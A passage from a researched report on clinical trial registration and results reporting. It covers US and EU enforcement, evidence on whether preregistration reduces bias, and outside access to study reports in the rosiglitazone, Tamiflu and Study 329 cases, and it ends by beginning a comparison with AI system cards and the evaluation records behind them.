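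US law allows a company to register a trial up to 21 days after the first patient enrols, but journals that follow the editors' rule require registration by the time that patient enrols. The difference hardly matters for most trials, because nobody knows much about the results three weeks into a long blinded trial. It could matter in a short, unblinded trial, where investigators might see a pattern in the first patients before they commit to an outcome measure.

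After registering, the company must review the entry at least once a year and report some changes, such as the end of recruitment, within 30 days. The registry also lets the company change the trial's outcomes, even after the last patient has finished. It could, for example, replace blood pressure at week 12 with blood pressure at week 6. But the registry keeps every earlier version with its date, and any visitor can compare two versions side by side.

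Neither the editors nor US law required a full statistical analysis plan at registration, which is the biggest weakness in the design. A registered outcome specifies what will be measured and when, but not how the company will handle patients who drop out, which patients it will count, or what it will adjust for. A new way of handling dropouts turned desvenlafaxine's two failed trials into a published success, and even a registry entry filed on time and never altered would not have exposed that change.

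### Reporting the results

The company must post its results as tables within 12 months of the primary completion date, which is when the investigators collect the last measurement for the primary outcome. The tables show how many patients started and finished, what the groups were like at the outset, the result for each primary and secondary outcome, and the deaths and other adverse events. The format has no discussion section, which removes one of the main places for spin.

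For trials that reached primary completion after the regulation took effect in January 2017, the company must also upload the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, with amendments, though it may redact trade secrets and personal details. This partly repairs the weakness at registration, because readers can check the reported analysis against the planned one. But the company uploads the plan when it already knows the results, so readers have to rely on the dates printed in the document, whereas the registry dates the original entry.

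A company can delay its results by up to two more years if it certifies before the deadline that the FDA has not yet approved the drug, or that it is seeking approval for a new use. If the FDA approves the drug in the meantime, the results are due 30 days later. Lawmakers allowed this delay to protect companies from rivals who might learn from their unfinished research, but it means a drug can be on sale for a month before its trial results appear in the registry. Sponsors can also ask for an extension for good cause.

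Staff at the National Library of Medicine review each submission for errors and missing information. For instance, they would return a table that gave the patients' average age as 200, or an outcome with no unit of measurement. TranspariMED, a campaign group for trial transparency, notes that American results often need several rounds of this review to meet basic standards. The reviewers don't have the patients' records, so they can't tell whether a plausible number is true.

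| | Journal editors' rule | US law (FDAAA) | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2005 | 2007; full regulation 2017 | 2022 |
| Trials | Any that assign people to a health intervention | Most trials of FDA-regulated products after phase 1 | Drug trials in the EU |
| Registration deadline | By first enrolment | 21 days after first enrolment | Part of applying for permission |
| Results in registry | Not required | 12 months after primary completion | 12 months after the trial ends; 6 if it includes children |
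| Longest routine delay | None | 2 more years | Extension only if granted in advance |
| Who enforces | Each editor | FDA, and agencies that give grants | National regulators |
| Penalty | No publication | Fines, loss of grants, prosecution | Fines set by each country |

The EU deadlines come from EMA's *CTIS public portal* (2024) and, for the rule on extensions, from a letter that Health Action International (2026) and other health groups sent to the agency's board. European sponsors must also post a summary in plain language. (Publication of the much longer clinical study reports falls under separate rules, which a later section covers.)

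### American enforcement

The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of trials that were very likely covered by the law and past the reporting deadline had no results in the registry. On 30 March, it had asked more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for over 3,000 trials, to comply voluntarily. For some of those trials, they had already submitted results that were still in quality review.

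Nobody knows exactly what share of results is missing. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) contrasts the FDA's figure with 21.5% from a widely used independent tracker. The group blames this uncertainty on the wording of the law, because FDA staff must check each trial's files to determine whether the law covers it. The agency avoided that work by searching the registry for likely cases and sending automated emails.

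A formal penalty takes much longer. *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (Clinical Research News, 2020) describes the steps. The FDA first sends a private warning called a pre-notice and gives the sponsor 30 days to comply. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency publishes a notice of noncompliance and allows another 30 days. It decides whether to seek a fine only after that. Before adjustment for inflation, the fine can reach $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 for each further day of noncompliance. The FDA can also seek an injunction or criminal prosecution, and agencies can withhold grant money.

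Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, counted 232 FDA pre-notices since 2013 and eight notices since 2021. The eight recipients listed on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* notices page in July 2026 were two individual doctors, an Italian foundation and five companies, none of them among the industry's largest. The page listed no fines for any of them. In October the FDA sent two more notices, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). TranspariMED, which updated its account in November, knew of no fine ever having been imposed.

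Ten notices in five and a half years is fewer than two a year. With some 3,000 trials apparently in breach, a sponsor that ignores the deadline has well under a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving a notice in any given year. The daily fine starts only 30 days after a notice, so for nearly every overdue trial it has never started. A full year of fines would come to about $3.65 million, which might ruin a small laboratory but is modest for a company that has spent tens of millions on a pivotal trial and expects unfavorable results to hurt sales.

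When the FDA announced the messages, its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies were "far too often" suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in this field, reply that most failures they see are breakdowns in process, such as missed deadlines, staff departures, or a sponsor going out of business. TranspariMED thinks deliberate concealment is rare in universities, where researchers gain little by writing up a treatment that didn't work. These explanations are compatible. If disappointing trials are the ones researchers neglect to report, the public record is biased towards success, just as it would be if they had hidden the results deliberately.

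Companies generally comply better than universities. In January 2018, Ben Goldacre's group at Oxford checked more than 7,200 trials due to report on the older European register. Commercial sponsors had posted results for 68% of their trials, compared with 11% for universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors. A 2020 study in *The Lancet* by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found a smaller gap in the United States, where industry sponsors had about three times the odds of reporting on time that non-industry sponsors outside the US government had. Large companies have departments that handle regulatory deadlines, while a university may leave the job to each investigator. But a high reporting rate is less reassuring from companies, because they have more to gain from choosing which results to leave out.

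Critics doubt that emails will be enough. Christopher Morten, a law professor behind a petition asking the FDA to impose fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". TranspariMED, which had suggested the mass email, expects it to bring in hundreds of missing results and plans to obtain the list of recipients to check whether it does.

### European enforcement

The EMA runs CTIS, but only national regulators can fine sponsors for missing results. An older survey covered in RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public* found that the maximum fine was €25,000 to €50,000 in most countries and €250,000 in Belgium. According to Citeline's *CTIS results in the spotlight* (2026), no sponsor was known to have been penalised for failing to report results in CTIS as of August 2026.

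In May 2026, Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* described a study he had led of the first 234 trials due to post results under the law. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late. The other 98, or 42%, had no substantive results. The team also found 47 documents, uploaded as results, that left out the number of participants, the data for at least one primary outcome, or both. In some cases the researchers couldn't tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. Bruckner founded TranspariMED, so he has a position in this debate, but his team has put its data and code online.

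Twenty health groups then wrote to the EMA's board. The agency replied on 2 July with *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), which lists what it and the national regulators were doing. The registry had begun emailing sponsors directly, as well as alerting them inside the system. National regulators could now track late results in their own countries, which one of them had told TranspariMED it could not do. The agency had rewritten its instructions to sponsors and promised to include results in its quarterly reports by the end of the year. Member states were "considering further measures", and the letter does not mention fines.

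The new figures appeared within months. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of due trials lacked results by the EMA's latest count. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% in Bruckner's earlier sample. Regulators apparently don't check the contents of uploaded files, so the EMA may count documents that Bruckner's team rejected. If each of the 47 deficient documents belonged to a different one of the 98 unreported trials, counting every upload would have reduced the missing share in his sample to 22%. The EMA also knows which sponsors have extensions, and its count covers more trials and a later date. Some of the fall is probably real, since sponsors had received reminders in the meantime, but the published figures can't show how much.

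Data from the older register give some support for reminders. The trade body RAPS (2019) reported an EMA count in which 68.2% of trials due to report had results in April 2019, up from the 49.5% that Goldacre's group had found 15 months earlier, though the two counts used different sets of trials. Regulators in six countries later began to chase sponsors for results, and TranspariMED judged their efforts "remarkably successful". Reminders work best on sponsors who forgot to report, and Bruckner points out that the EMA's system has no next step, such as a formal warning letter, for those who read the reminders and still do nothing.

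### Why the editors succeeded first

The editors had no legal powers, yet they changed sponsors' behaviour in a summer. The US government took a decade to finish its regulation and has still not fined anyone. Much of the difference comes from who had to act. The editors required any sponsor that wanted to publish to produce a registration number, which an editor could check in a minute. Under US law, the FDA has to find the missing results, prove that the law covers the trial, send two warnings and wait at least 60 days before it can seek a fine.

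The deadline also helped, because a sponsor that missed it could not go back and register before enrolment, and an editor who applied the rule strictly would refuse the paper for good. If a sponsor misses the legal deadline for results, it can wait for the FDA's warning and then post them, probably without a fine. The editors also asked for less work. Sponsors only had to submit a short form to an existing free public registry, describing a trial they had already planned. The law requires tables of results, which take far more work and may embarrass the company.

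The registration rule would not have helped if sponsors could simply have taken their papers elsewhere. But several of the most prestigious journals adopted it together, and companies need such journals because doctors read them and sales staff hand out their articles. AI developers, by contrast, publish system cards on their own websites, so no editor can reject the cards.

Editors have since applied the rule unevenly. *Clinical Trial Registration* notes that many journals refuse trials registered late or not at all, but that late registration is still common and peer reviewers may rarely consult the registry. The rule also has no effect on a company that doesn't want to publish. Such a company can register a trial on time, see it fail and never write it up, and still comply with the rule. Only the laws on reporting results cover that trial.

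## Whether registration has reduced bias

Researchers have studied the effect of registration by comparing trials from before and after the rules came in, comparing trials registered on time with trials registered late, and checking published articles against the original plans. These methods measure different things, and the findings don't all agree. Nobody has run the most direct test, which would be to require a random half of trials to register and compare their results with the rest.

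### Before and after the rules

The biggest drop in positive results comes from a small sample. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and food supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only two of the 25 published later. All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

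One explanation is that investigators used to measure many outcomes and present whichever came out well as the main result. Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If investigators had been free to choose the main outcome at the end, about half of the 25 trials could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate.

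Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. The later trials didn't face tougher comparators, since 60% of trials in the first period and 64% in the second used a placebo. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and their influence should have made favorable results more common. The institute hadn't started testing unproven substances, because nearly all the treatments had already been studied. However, routine heart care had improved, so the treatments being tested may have had less added benefit. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

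The early trials also often had easier targets. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, while most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. But the gap remains when only trials that counted such events are compared. Based on the paper's tables, 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

The evidence that registration caused the fall is weaker than the counts suggest, because 18 of the 25 later trials had received funding before the registry opened in 2000. Most of them probably registered partway through. Investigators who register late can still commit to outcomes before seeing any results, but not from the start of the trial. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall, since their sample was small and much else changed around 2000.

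Oostrom measured bias more directly, as the extra benefit a drug appears to have when its manufacturer is involved in the trial. This sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations before the journal editors' 2005 rule. In trials published after 2005 it was 0.155 lower, at about 0.07. When she divided the sample by registration instead of date, the effect was 0.19 in unregistered trials and zero in registered ones. The difference between registered and unregistered trials was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%, and only 12% of her sample was registered.

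The two comparisons overlap because, among trials of the same pair of drugs, the registered ones came about ten years later than the unregistered ones. Both comparisons therefore partly measure change over time. Oostrom notes that attitudes to transparency were changing in the same years, and that the sponsorship effect kept falling after Congress ordered companies in 2007 to post results. The effect of registration can't be separated from these other changes in her data.

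### Registering on time and registering late

Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, compared 4,810 phase 2 and phase 3 drug trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, with 10,120 p-values for primary outcomes. About three-quarters were registered on or before the day the first patient enrolled. The rest were registered later, some after the trial was over.

Their test looks for a cluster of p-values just below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A trial's p-value depends on the drug's true effect, the size of the trial and luck, none of which should make 0.049 much more likely than 0.051. If investigators report everything as planned, a chart of many trials' p-values should therefore run smoothly through the threshold. If some of them try one analysis after another until something succeeds, which researchers call p-hacking, or leave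 out results that narrowly miss, the chart will show a jump at the threshold, with many more results just below 0.05 than just above it.

Decker and Ottaviani found that among trials registered late, primary outcome results were 54% denser just past the threshold for statistical significance than just short of it. They found no significant jump at the threshold among trials registered in advance, or for secondary outcomes in either group. The lack of a jump for secondary outcomes fits the suspicion of manipulation, because a company gains much less by improving a result that won't decide whether the trial succeeded.

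Registration may still not be the cause of the difference, since a careful company might both register on time and analyse its data honestly. Companies do seem to differ in this way. An earlier study of the same registry, *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020), found a significant jump only in phase 3 trials run by companies outside the ten largest.

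To deal with this problem, Decker and Ottaviani used sponsor fixed effects, a statistical adjustment that compares each sponsor's trials only with one another. The estimate therefore comes only from sponsors that have registered some trials on time and others late. It shows whether the trials they registered late succeed by a narrow margin more often than those they registered on time.

For this comparison, Decker and Ottaviani used only results in a narrow band around the significance threshold, with p-values between about 0.03 and 0.08. Before adjustment, 63% of these results were significant in trials registered late, against about 55% in trials registered in advance. With sponsor fixed effects, the gap was 10 to 12 percentage points, but it was significant only at the 10% level. The gap vanished or reversed when they halved the width of the band, and shrank to 2 or 3 points when they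 widened it by half.

Small samples may explain some of that instability, and real differences between drugs can blur the comparison in a wider band. Even so, the evidence from within companies is much weaker than the evidence from the original jump. Sponsor fixed effects also can't adjust for differences among the many teams at a large company.

The method can't detect every kind of bias either. Fewer than 10% of the eligible trials in the registry had reported an exact p-value, and more than half had reported no results at all. If a company reported nothing from its failed trials, the test could detect this only if those trials had narrowly missed the significance threshold. Discussing a similar project on his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) argued that investigators who choose their analysis after seeing the data can mislead people without producing a pile-up of results at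 the threshold.

### Studies that found no effect

Gelman was discussing a study in which Albert Fang, Grant Gordon and Macartan Humphreys compared medical journals before and after the editors' 2005 rule. They registered their analysis plan before looking at the data and invited readers to guess the results. One of their measures was the share of p-values just below 0.05. According to Decker and Ottaviani, they found no evidence that the rule had reduced publication bias.

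Readers of Gelman's blog had already pointed out why such a result would be hard to interpret. If the data recorded only the year of publication, the study couldn't separate the effect of the rule from the effects of anything else that changed around 2005. Journal editors might also have kept preferring significant results and picked them from among the registered trials, so the p-values in their journals would look much the same as before even if researchers had become more honest about each trial.

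Rasmussen, Lee and Bero found a similar result when they compared registered and unregistered published trials of new cancer drugs. Registration alone did not seem to make favourable findings less common, according to *Effect of oncology trial registration on published findings* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE).

Economists have studied whether registration reduces bias in their own experiments, which often try out a social programme on randomly chosen people. Decker and Ottaviani report that Abrams, Libgober and List found no effect of registration on signs of p-hacking in a random sample of such studies. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles in leading economics journals and also found no meaningful difference between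 registered and unregistered experiments.

But Brodeur and colleagues did find a difference between registered experiments with only a basic entry and those with a full analysis plan, which ideally sets out the outcomes, the statistical model and the rules for cleaning the data. Among results close to the significance threshold, the share that was significant was about 10 percentage points lower in the experiments with full plans. They also estimated that a significant result was 1.4 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one when the experiment had a full plan, and 2.1 times as likely when it had only a basic entry.

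These findings don't necessarily contradict those from drug trials. Brodeur and colleagues counted an experiment as registered if the entry came before the experiment ended, so some researchers may have seen part of their data before registering. Randomised experiments in economics also show fairly little p-hacking to begin with, which leaves less for registration to remove. A drug trial's registry entry names a primary outcome and when it will be measured, whereas the average article in their sample contained 51 test results, so a basic entry may constrain a drug company more than it constrains an economist.

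### Switched outcomes

All these studies infer from patterns in the results that investigators departed from their plans. In *COMPare*, a team at Oxford looked for the departures directly (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019). They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they found the outcomes that the investigators had named before it began, using the protocol if it was public and the registry if it wasn't, and then searched the article for each outcome.

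They counted a change as misreporting only if the article didn't disclose it. Investigators sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome, and CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting trials, allows this if the article discloses and explains the change. Even by that standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, an average of more than five per trial, without disclosing that they were new.

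The team chose not to judge motives or whether a change affected the trial's conclusion, so the 87% includes both minor and serious omissions. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that found eight studies of whether switching favoured significant results, and in those studies it did so in half of the trials.

The team then sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all seven of theirs online immediately. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received.

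Some of the editors' replies suggest that they didn't see checking as their job. *JAMA* wrote that inaccurate registrations were "more of an issue for the individuals overseeing the trial registries". The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry and the protocol, a task that took the Oxford team between one and seven hours per trial. Both journals said they had no room to report every planned outcome, but their articles in the sample included 116 undeclared new outcomes.

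The editors of *Annals* made a better argument, that registry entries are often vague or out of date, that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, and that specifying them in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". These are good reasons to let investigators change an outcome, but not to leave the change out of the article. The *New England Journal* did better than its replies might suggest. Its articles correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes, the best record of the five journals, and 19 of its 22 trials had a public protocol from before the trial started.

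### What makes registration work

Early registration seems to matter because it limits what investigators can know when they commit themselves. Decker and Ottaviani divided the trials registered late into two roughly equal groups. Results clustered just past the significance threshold only in the group registered after more than a tenth of the trial's duration had passed, though each group was too small for the jump to be statistically significant. For the half of all trials that lasted more than two years, a tenth of the duration was more than ten weeks, far longer than the 21-day grace period in US law.

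Early registration protects only the choices that the entry specifies. The best evidence for detailed plans is the comparison by Brodeur and colleagues, which comes from economics. Researchers who write a full plan may also be more careful in other ways, so the plan may not account for the whole 10-point difference. Still, the desvenlafaxine trials show how much a basic entry can leave unspecified.

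The evidence that someone must check the plan is less direct, because none of these studies compared trials that editors had checked with trials that they hadn't. COMPare shows that investigators and journals often ignore a public plan when nobody checks it. This was already a complaint in 2009, when a study in *JAMA* examined how registries were working. Ian Roberts, an epidemiologist who was not involved in the study, blamed "a lack of implementation and enforcement", according to The Scientist's *Trial registries not working*.

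Readers can't check an article against a trial's registration if the article is never published. Most registered cancer trials were still unpublished when Rasmussen, Lee and Bero did their study. Some journals offer registered reports, in which they agree to publish a study based on its question and methods before anyone knows the results. This removes the temptation to withhold negative results. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence from psychology that researchers report more negative results in registered reports.

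The later heart-institute trials came closer than most to meeting all these conditions. Their articles all named a primary outcome, the institute helped to run most of them, and large trials of this kind are nearly always published. This may partly explain why positive results fell so much further there than in the other studies. A company that registers a trial on its own, and that nobody checks, shouldn't be expected to show the same improvement.

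## Outside access to trial reports and patient data

Even a complete registry entry that includes results doesn't show how the company summarized thousands of individual observations. To check that, outsiders need documents that companies have traditionally given only to regulators.

### From a patient's words to a published average

Zarin and Tse, who both worked on ClinicalTrials.gov, published *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System (TRS)* in 2016. The paper describes a trial's results as the end of a chain of decisions. Suppose the primary outcome is the change in a tumour's size after three months. The researchers choose a type of scan and a method for turning images into measurements. They measure each patient's tumour twice, decide what to do about unreadable images and patients who dropped out, and calculate an average. The protocol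 specifies some of these choices in advance, and the researchers make the rest using expert judgement. A reader who sees only the average can't tell whether another reasonable choice would have changed it.

The journal article is the shortest account of a trial, and its authors can leave out a planned outcome or an uncommon side effect. A registry summary should include every planned outcome and serious adverse event, but readers have to accept the company's classification of each event. A clinical study report adds the protocol, the analysis plan and far more detailed tables. The company also writes this report, and its tables use the same classifications.

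Patient-level data include coded datasets, which let a researcher rerun the statistics, and case report forms, which staff fill in as they see each patient. The case report forms describe events before anyone at the company has classified them, so only they can show that someone filed a suicide attempt under a milder heading.

Even complete patient-level data can't reveal a missing trial. Zarin and Tse therefore treat registration as the foundation and patient-level data as the top layer, which is of little use without the layers below it.

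### Rosiglitazone: summaries were enough to raise the alarm

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold rosiglitazone (Avandia) to lower blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. The 2004 paroxetine settlement required GSK to post summaries of its trials, including unpublished ones. Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski used these summaries in a 2007 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many trials. *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs, reports that they combined 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high on rosiglitazone as in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). The odds of death from cardiovascular causes were 1.64 times as high, but the interval (0.98 to 2.74) included the possibility of no difference. That July, the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk of heart trouble. The EMA suspended it in 2010.

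The finding was fragile because the trials recorded few heart attacks. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, warn that when events are this rare, the result can vary substantially with the pooling method. GSK's own long-term trial, RECORD, found no increase in heart attacks, and an independent reassessment of its data reached the same conclusion, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*.

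Researchers later obtained patient-level data for 33 trials with 21,156 patients and published *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020). According to SPS, a medicines information service of Britain's National Health Service, the researchers linked the drug to increased cardiovascular risk, especially heart failure. Heart attacks were more common on rosiglitazone in each analysis, but the strength of the evidence varied, and the estimated increase was smaller when the researchers added trials for which they had only summaries. Doctors had learned of the possible danger from trial summaries 13 years earlier, but couldn't determine its size from them.

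### Tamiflu: four years for the full reports

Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu (oseltamivir), Roche's antiviral drug. American health officials expected it to reduce hospital admissions and save lives. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most, and perhaps all, claims of these benefits to a 2003 meta-analysis of ten Roche trials. Only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

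The FDA knew of the same trials and had reached the opposite conclusion. It required Tamiflu's label to state that the drug had not been shown to reduce complications, and it cited Roche for claiming otherwise. But other American health agencies kept making Roche's claim, and the FDA never challenged them.

Cochrane's reviewers had relied on the 2003 analysis in an earlier review. When they updated that review in 2009, they asked Roche for the data behind the analysis. Doshi and his colleagues, who were on the team, published the company's replies with their dates. In October 2009 Roche declined because another group was starting a similar analysis. It then offered a contract that would have kept all the data and the contract's existence secret, and the reviewers refused to sign. That December, Roche publicly promised to provide the "full study reports" for the ten trials within days.

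Roche sent the reviewers about 3,200 pages of extracts, without the protocols and their full history of amendments. In August 2010 it questioned the reviewers' independence. In April 2011 it told them that they had all the detail they needed, and that judging a drug's benefits and risks was the job of regulators. But Roche hadn't given the EMA the full reports for at least 15 trials either, apparently because the agency had never asked for them.

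The reviewers got tens of thousands of pages from the EMA under its freedom-of-information rules in 2011, and Roche agreed to release its reports in 2013. In April 2014, Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine announced the public release of 107 full study reports from the team's review, which also covered the rival drug Relenza.

The team's *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014) drew on study reports for 83 Tamiflu trials and formally analysed 20 of them. In adults, the drug shortened the time to first relief of symptoms by 16.8 hours (interval 8.4 to 25.1). It made no detectable difference to hospital admissions. Pneumonia was one percentage point less common among patients taking the drug, but no study report described confirming the cases with laboratory or other diagnostic tests. In the five trials that used a more detailed form to record pneumonia, the effect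 was not significant.

The reports also gave a clearer picture of harms. Tamiflu caused nausea in about one extra adult for every 28 treated and vomiting in one for every 22. When people took it to prevent flu, it caused an extra psychiatric event for about every 94 people, though the confidence interval was wide (36 to 1,538). Some trials had serious adverse events even though their published articles mentioned none.

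Not everyone accepted the conclusions, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept recommending oseltamivir. Cochrane's main analysis counted every treated patient, including those who turned out not to have influenza. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* cites a later meta-analysis, funded by Roche through an unrestricted grant, in which only patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza benefited. That supports the view that the drug acts on the virus. But doctors often prescribe it before they have a test result, and the average over all patients is then more useful to them.

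A more recent analysis, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, combined study reports with newer trials. Few patients went to hospital, so the analysis could have missed an effect. According to the paper, if there is one, doctors would have to treat very many people to prevent one admission. The modest benefit for symptoms has held up, but the claim that justified the stockpiles still lacks good support from trials in ordinary outpatients.

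### Study 329: back to the case forms

Study 329 compared paroxetine with placebo and an older antidepressant, imipramine, over eight weeks in 275 adolescents with major depression. The company that became GSK ran the trial at 12 centres from 1994. The 2001 journal article called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi, 2015).

In 2013 a group of researchers asked companies to correct misleading reports of their trials, and proposed that outsiders do so if the companies would not. GSK stood by the published article on Study 329. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, then reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol.

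Scores on a 52-point depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point difference between paroxetine and placebo was not statistically significant, and the protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Paroxetine also failed on every other planned measure of benefit. The article's significant results all came from four measures that did not appear in the protocol. The company said it had added them in an analysis plan before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment, but the researchers reanalysing the trial repeatedly asked for that plan and never received it.

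The study report was enough to expose the problem with the drug's benefits, because its figures matched those from the reanalysis. Assessing the harms took more work because the team reclassified the doctors' original descriptions, without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and checked some of them against the case forms.

| | Journal article | Company's study report | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
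| Suicidal or self-injuring patients, paroxetine (of 93) | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| The same, imipramine (of 95) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| The same, placebo (of 87) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All adverse events, paroxetine | 265 | 338 | 481 |

In both the 2001 article and the reanalysis, the rate of suicidal or self-injuring behaviour on paroxetine was about five times the rate on placebo. But the company had coded most of these events as "emotional lability", which few readers would take to mean a suicide attempt. The reanalysis counted more events, partly because it included the weeks when patients were coming off the drug.

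Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that other coders might classify three of the cases differently, and that two team members had worked for the plaintiffs' side in lawsuits over paroxetine. They published their data so that others could check the coding.

GSK let the team read about 77,000 pages of case forms, but only through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. The team spent about a thousand hours on the forms of 93 patients, a third of the total, and found at least 1,000 pages missing. In those forms it found 23 adverse events on paroxetine that GSK had never copied into the study report's listings.

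Zarin and Tse argue that present-day registration and results reporting could have exposed most of the problems with the paroxetine trials in children, including the unpublished trials and the new outcomes. Only detecting the misclassified harms required the case report forms. They also point out that many data-sharing proposals would release only the coded dataset, in which the harms would still have been misclassified.

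Correcting the published record has taken even longer than getting the data. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that the journal attached its first warning to the article in 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing. The journal was still reviewing the article that April.

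### What regulators and data platforms release

The FDA examines more of the raw evidence than other regulators but publishes less of what companies send. Companies submit patient-level data with their applications, and the agency's statisticians rerun the main analyses. The FDA publishes its own reviews of the drugs it approves. In 2018 it began a pilot scheme to publish study reports with companies' consent, but the scheme ended after covering one drug.

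The FDA has recently become more open about why it rejects drugs. It used to keep its rejection letters, called complete response letters, confidential, so investors and doctors had to rely on the company's account of the reasons. In 2015 FDA staff compared letters with companies' press releases and found that the releases omitted most of the agency's stated concerns. In July 2025 the agency published more than 200 redacted letters about drugs it had since approved. That September it added 89 more, including letters about drugs still unapproved, and said it would publish future letters promptly.

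The EMA has traditionally relied on companies' analyses but published their study reports. Its Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, covers the reports in applications made from 2015, whether or not the drug is approved. The agency suspended most publication in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023, starting with new active substances. The policy left the release of patient-level data to a later stage. In 2022 the EMA began a pilot in which companies could volunteer raw data for its reviewers to analyse.

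Health Canada has published study reports since 2019, including those for drugs it rejects. It had earlier refused to give Peter Doshi the reports on Tamiflu and several other products unless he signed a confidentiality agreement. A federal court ruled in 2018 that the refusal was unreasonable.

Patient-level data reach outsiders mainly through three platforms. ClinicalStudyDataRequest began as GSK's site in 2013, and other companies later joined. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project handles requests for Johnson & Johnson's trials, among others, and Vivli is a non-profit that hosts data from companies and universities. On each platform, researchers submit a proposal for review and, if it is approved, sign a data use agreement.

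| | What outsiders can get | Who analyses patient-level data | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Its reviews of approved drugs; rejection letters since 2025 | FDA statisticians, routinely | None |
| EMA | Redacted study reports | EMA reviewers, in a pilot | Terms of use |
| Health Canada | Redacted study reports, including for rejected drugs | Not part of public release | Non-commercial use |
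| YODA, Vivli, ClinicalStudyDataRequest | Patient-level data for listed trials | Approved researchers | Proposal and signed agreement |

The platforms offer the most detailed data, but companies decide which trials to list, so a researcher still needs a registry to find out which trials are missing. The regulators' releases are more complete for each drug they cover, but they leave out the patient-level records that exposed the misclassified harms in Study 329.

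### Privacy, secrets and hostile readers

Companies give three main reasons for withholding trial documents. The first is privacy, since a patient's age, hospital and rare illness may together identify them even without a name. The second is that the documents may help competitors. The third is that critics may search a large dataset until they find something alarming.

Redacting study reports addresses much of the first two objections. Doshi and colleagues found no commercially sensitive information in the Tamiflu reports that the EMA had released with minimal redactions. In 2020 the EU's highest court rejected the argument that a study report should be presumed confidential as a whole, so a company has to show which passages would harm it if released. To address the third objection, Doshi and colleagues propose that outside researchers register their analysis plans in advance, as drug companies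 do. Le Noury's team sent GSK such a plan before receiving the data.

Case forms are harder to redact because a patient's story may itself identify them. A secure room or remote desktop protects privacy by letting researchers read the records without taking copies, but a badly designed one can defeat its purpose. The team reanalysing Study 329 couldn't sort the forms, annotate them or give sets to several independent coders, so in effect only one person could read them.

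### The records behind an AI evaluation

A system card resembles a trial's journal article because the company decides what to include. The developer usually also has an internal report on each evaluation and transcripts of every prompt, answer and action in each attempt. It also has the scoring code that turned those attempts into a percentage, and the elicitation settings, such as the instructions, the tools and the number of tries. It may also have checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training.

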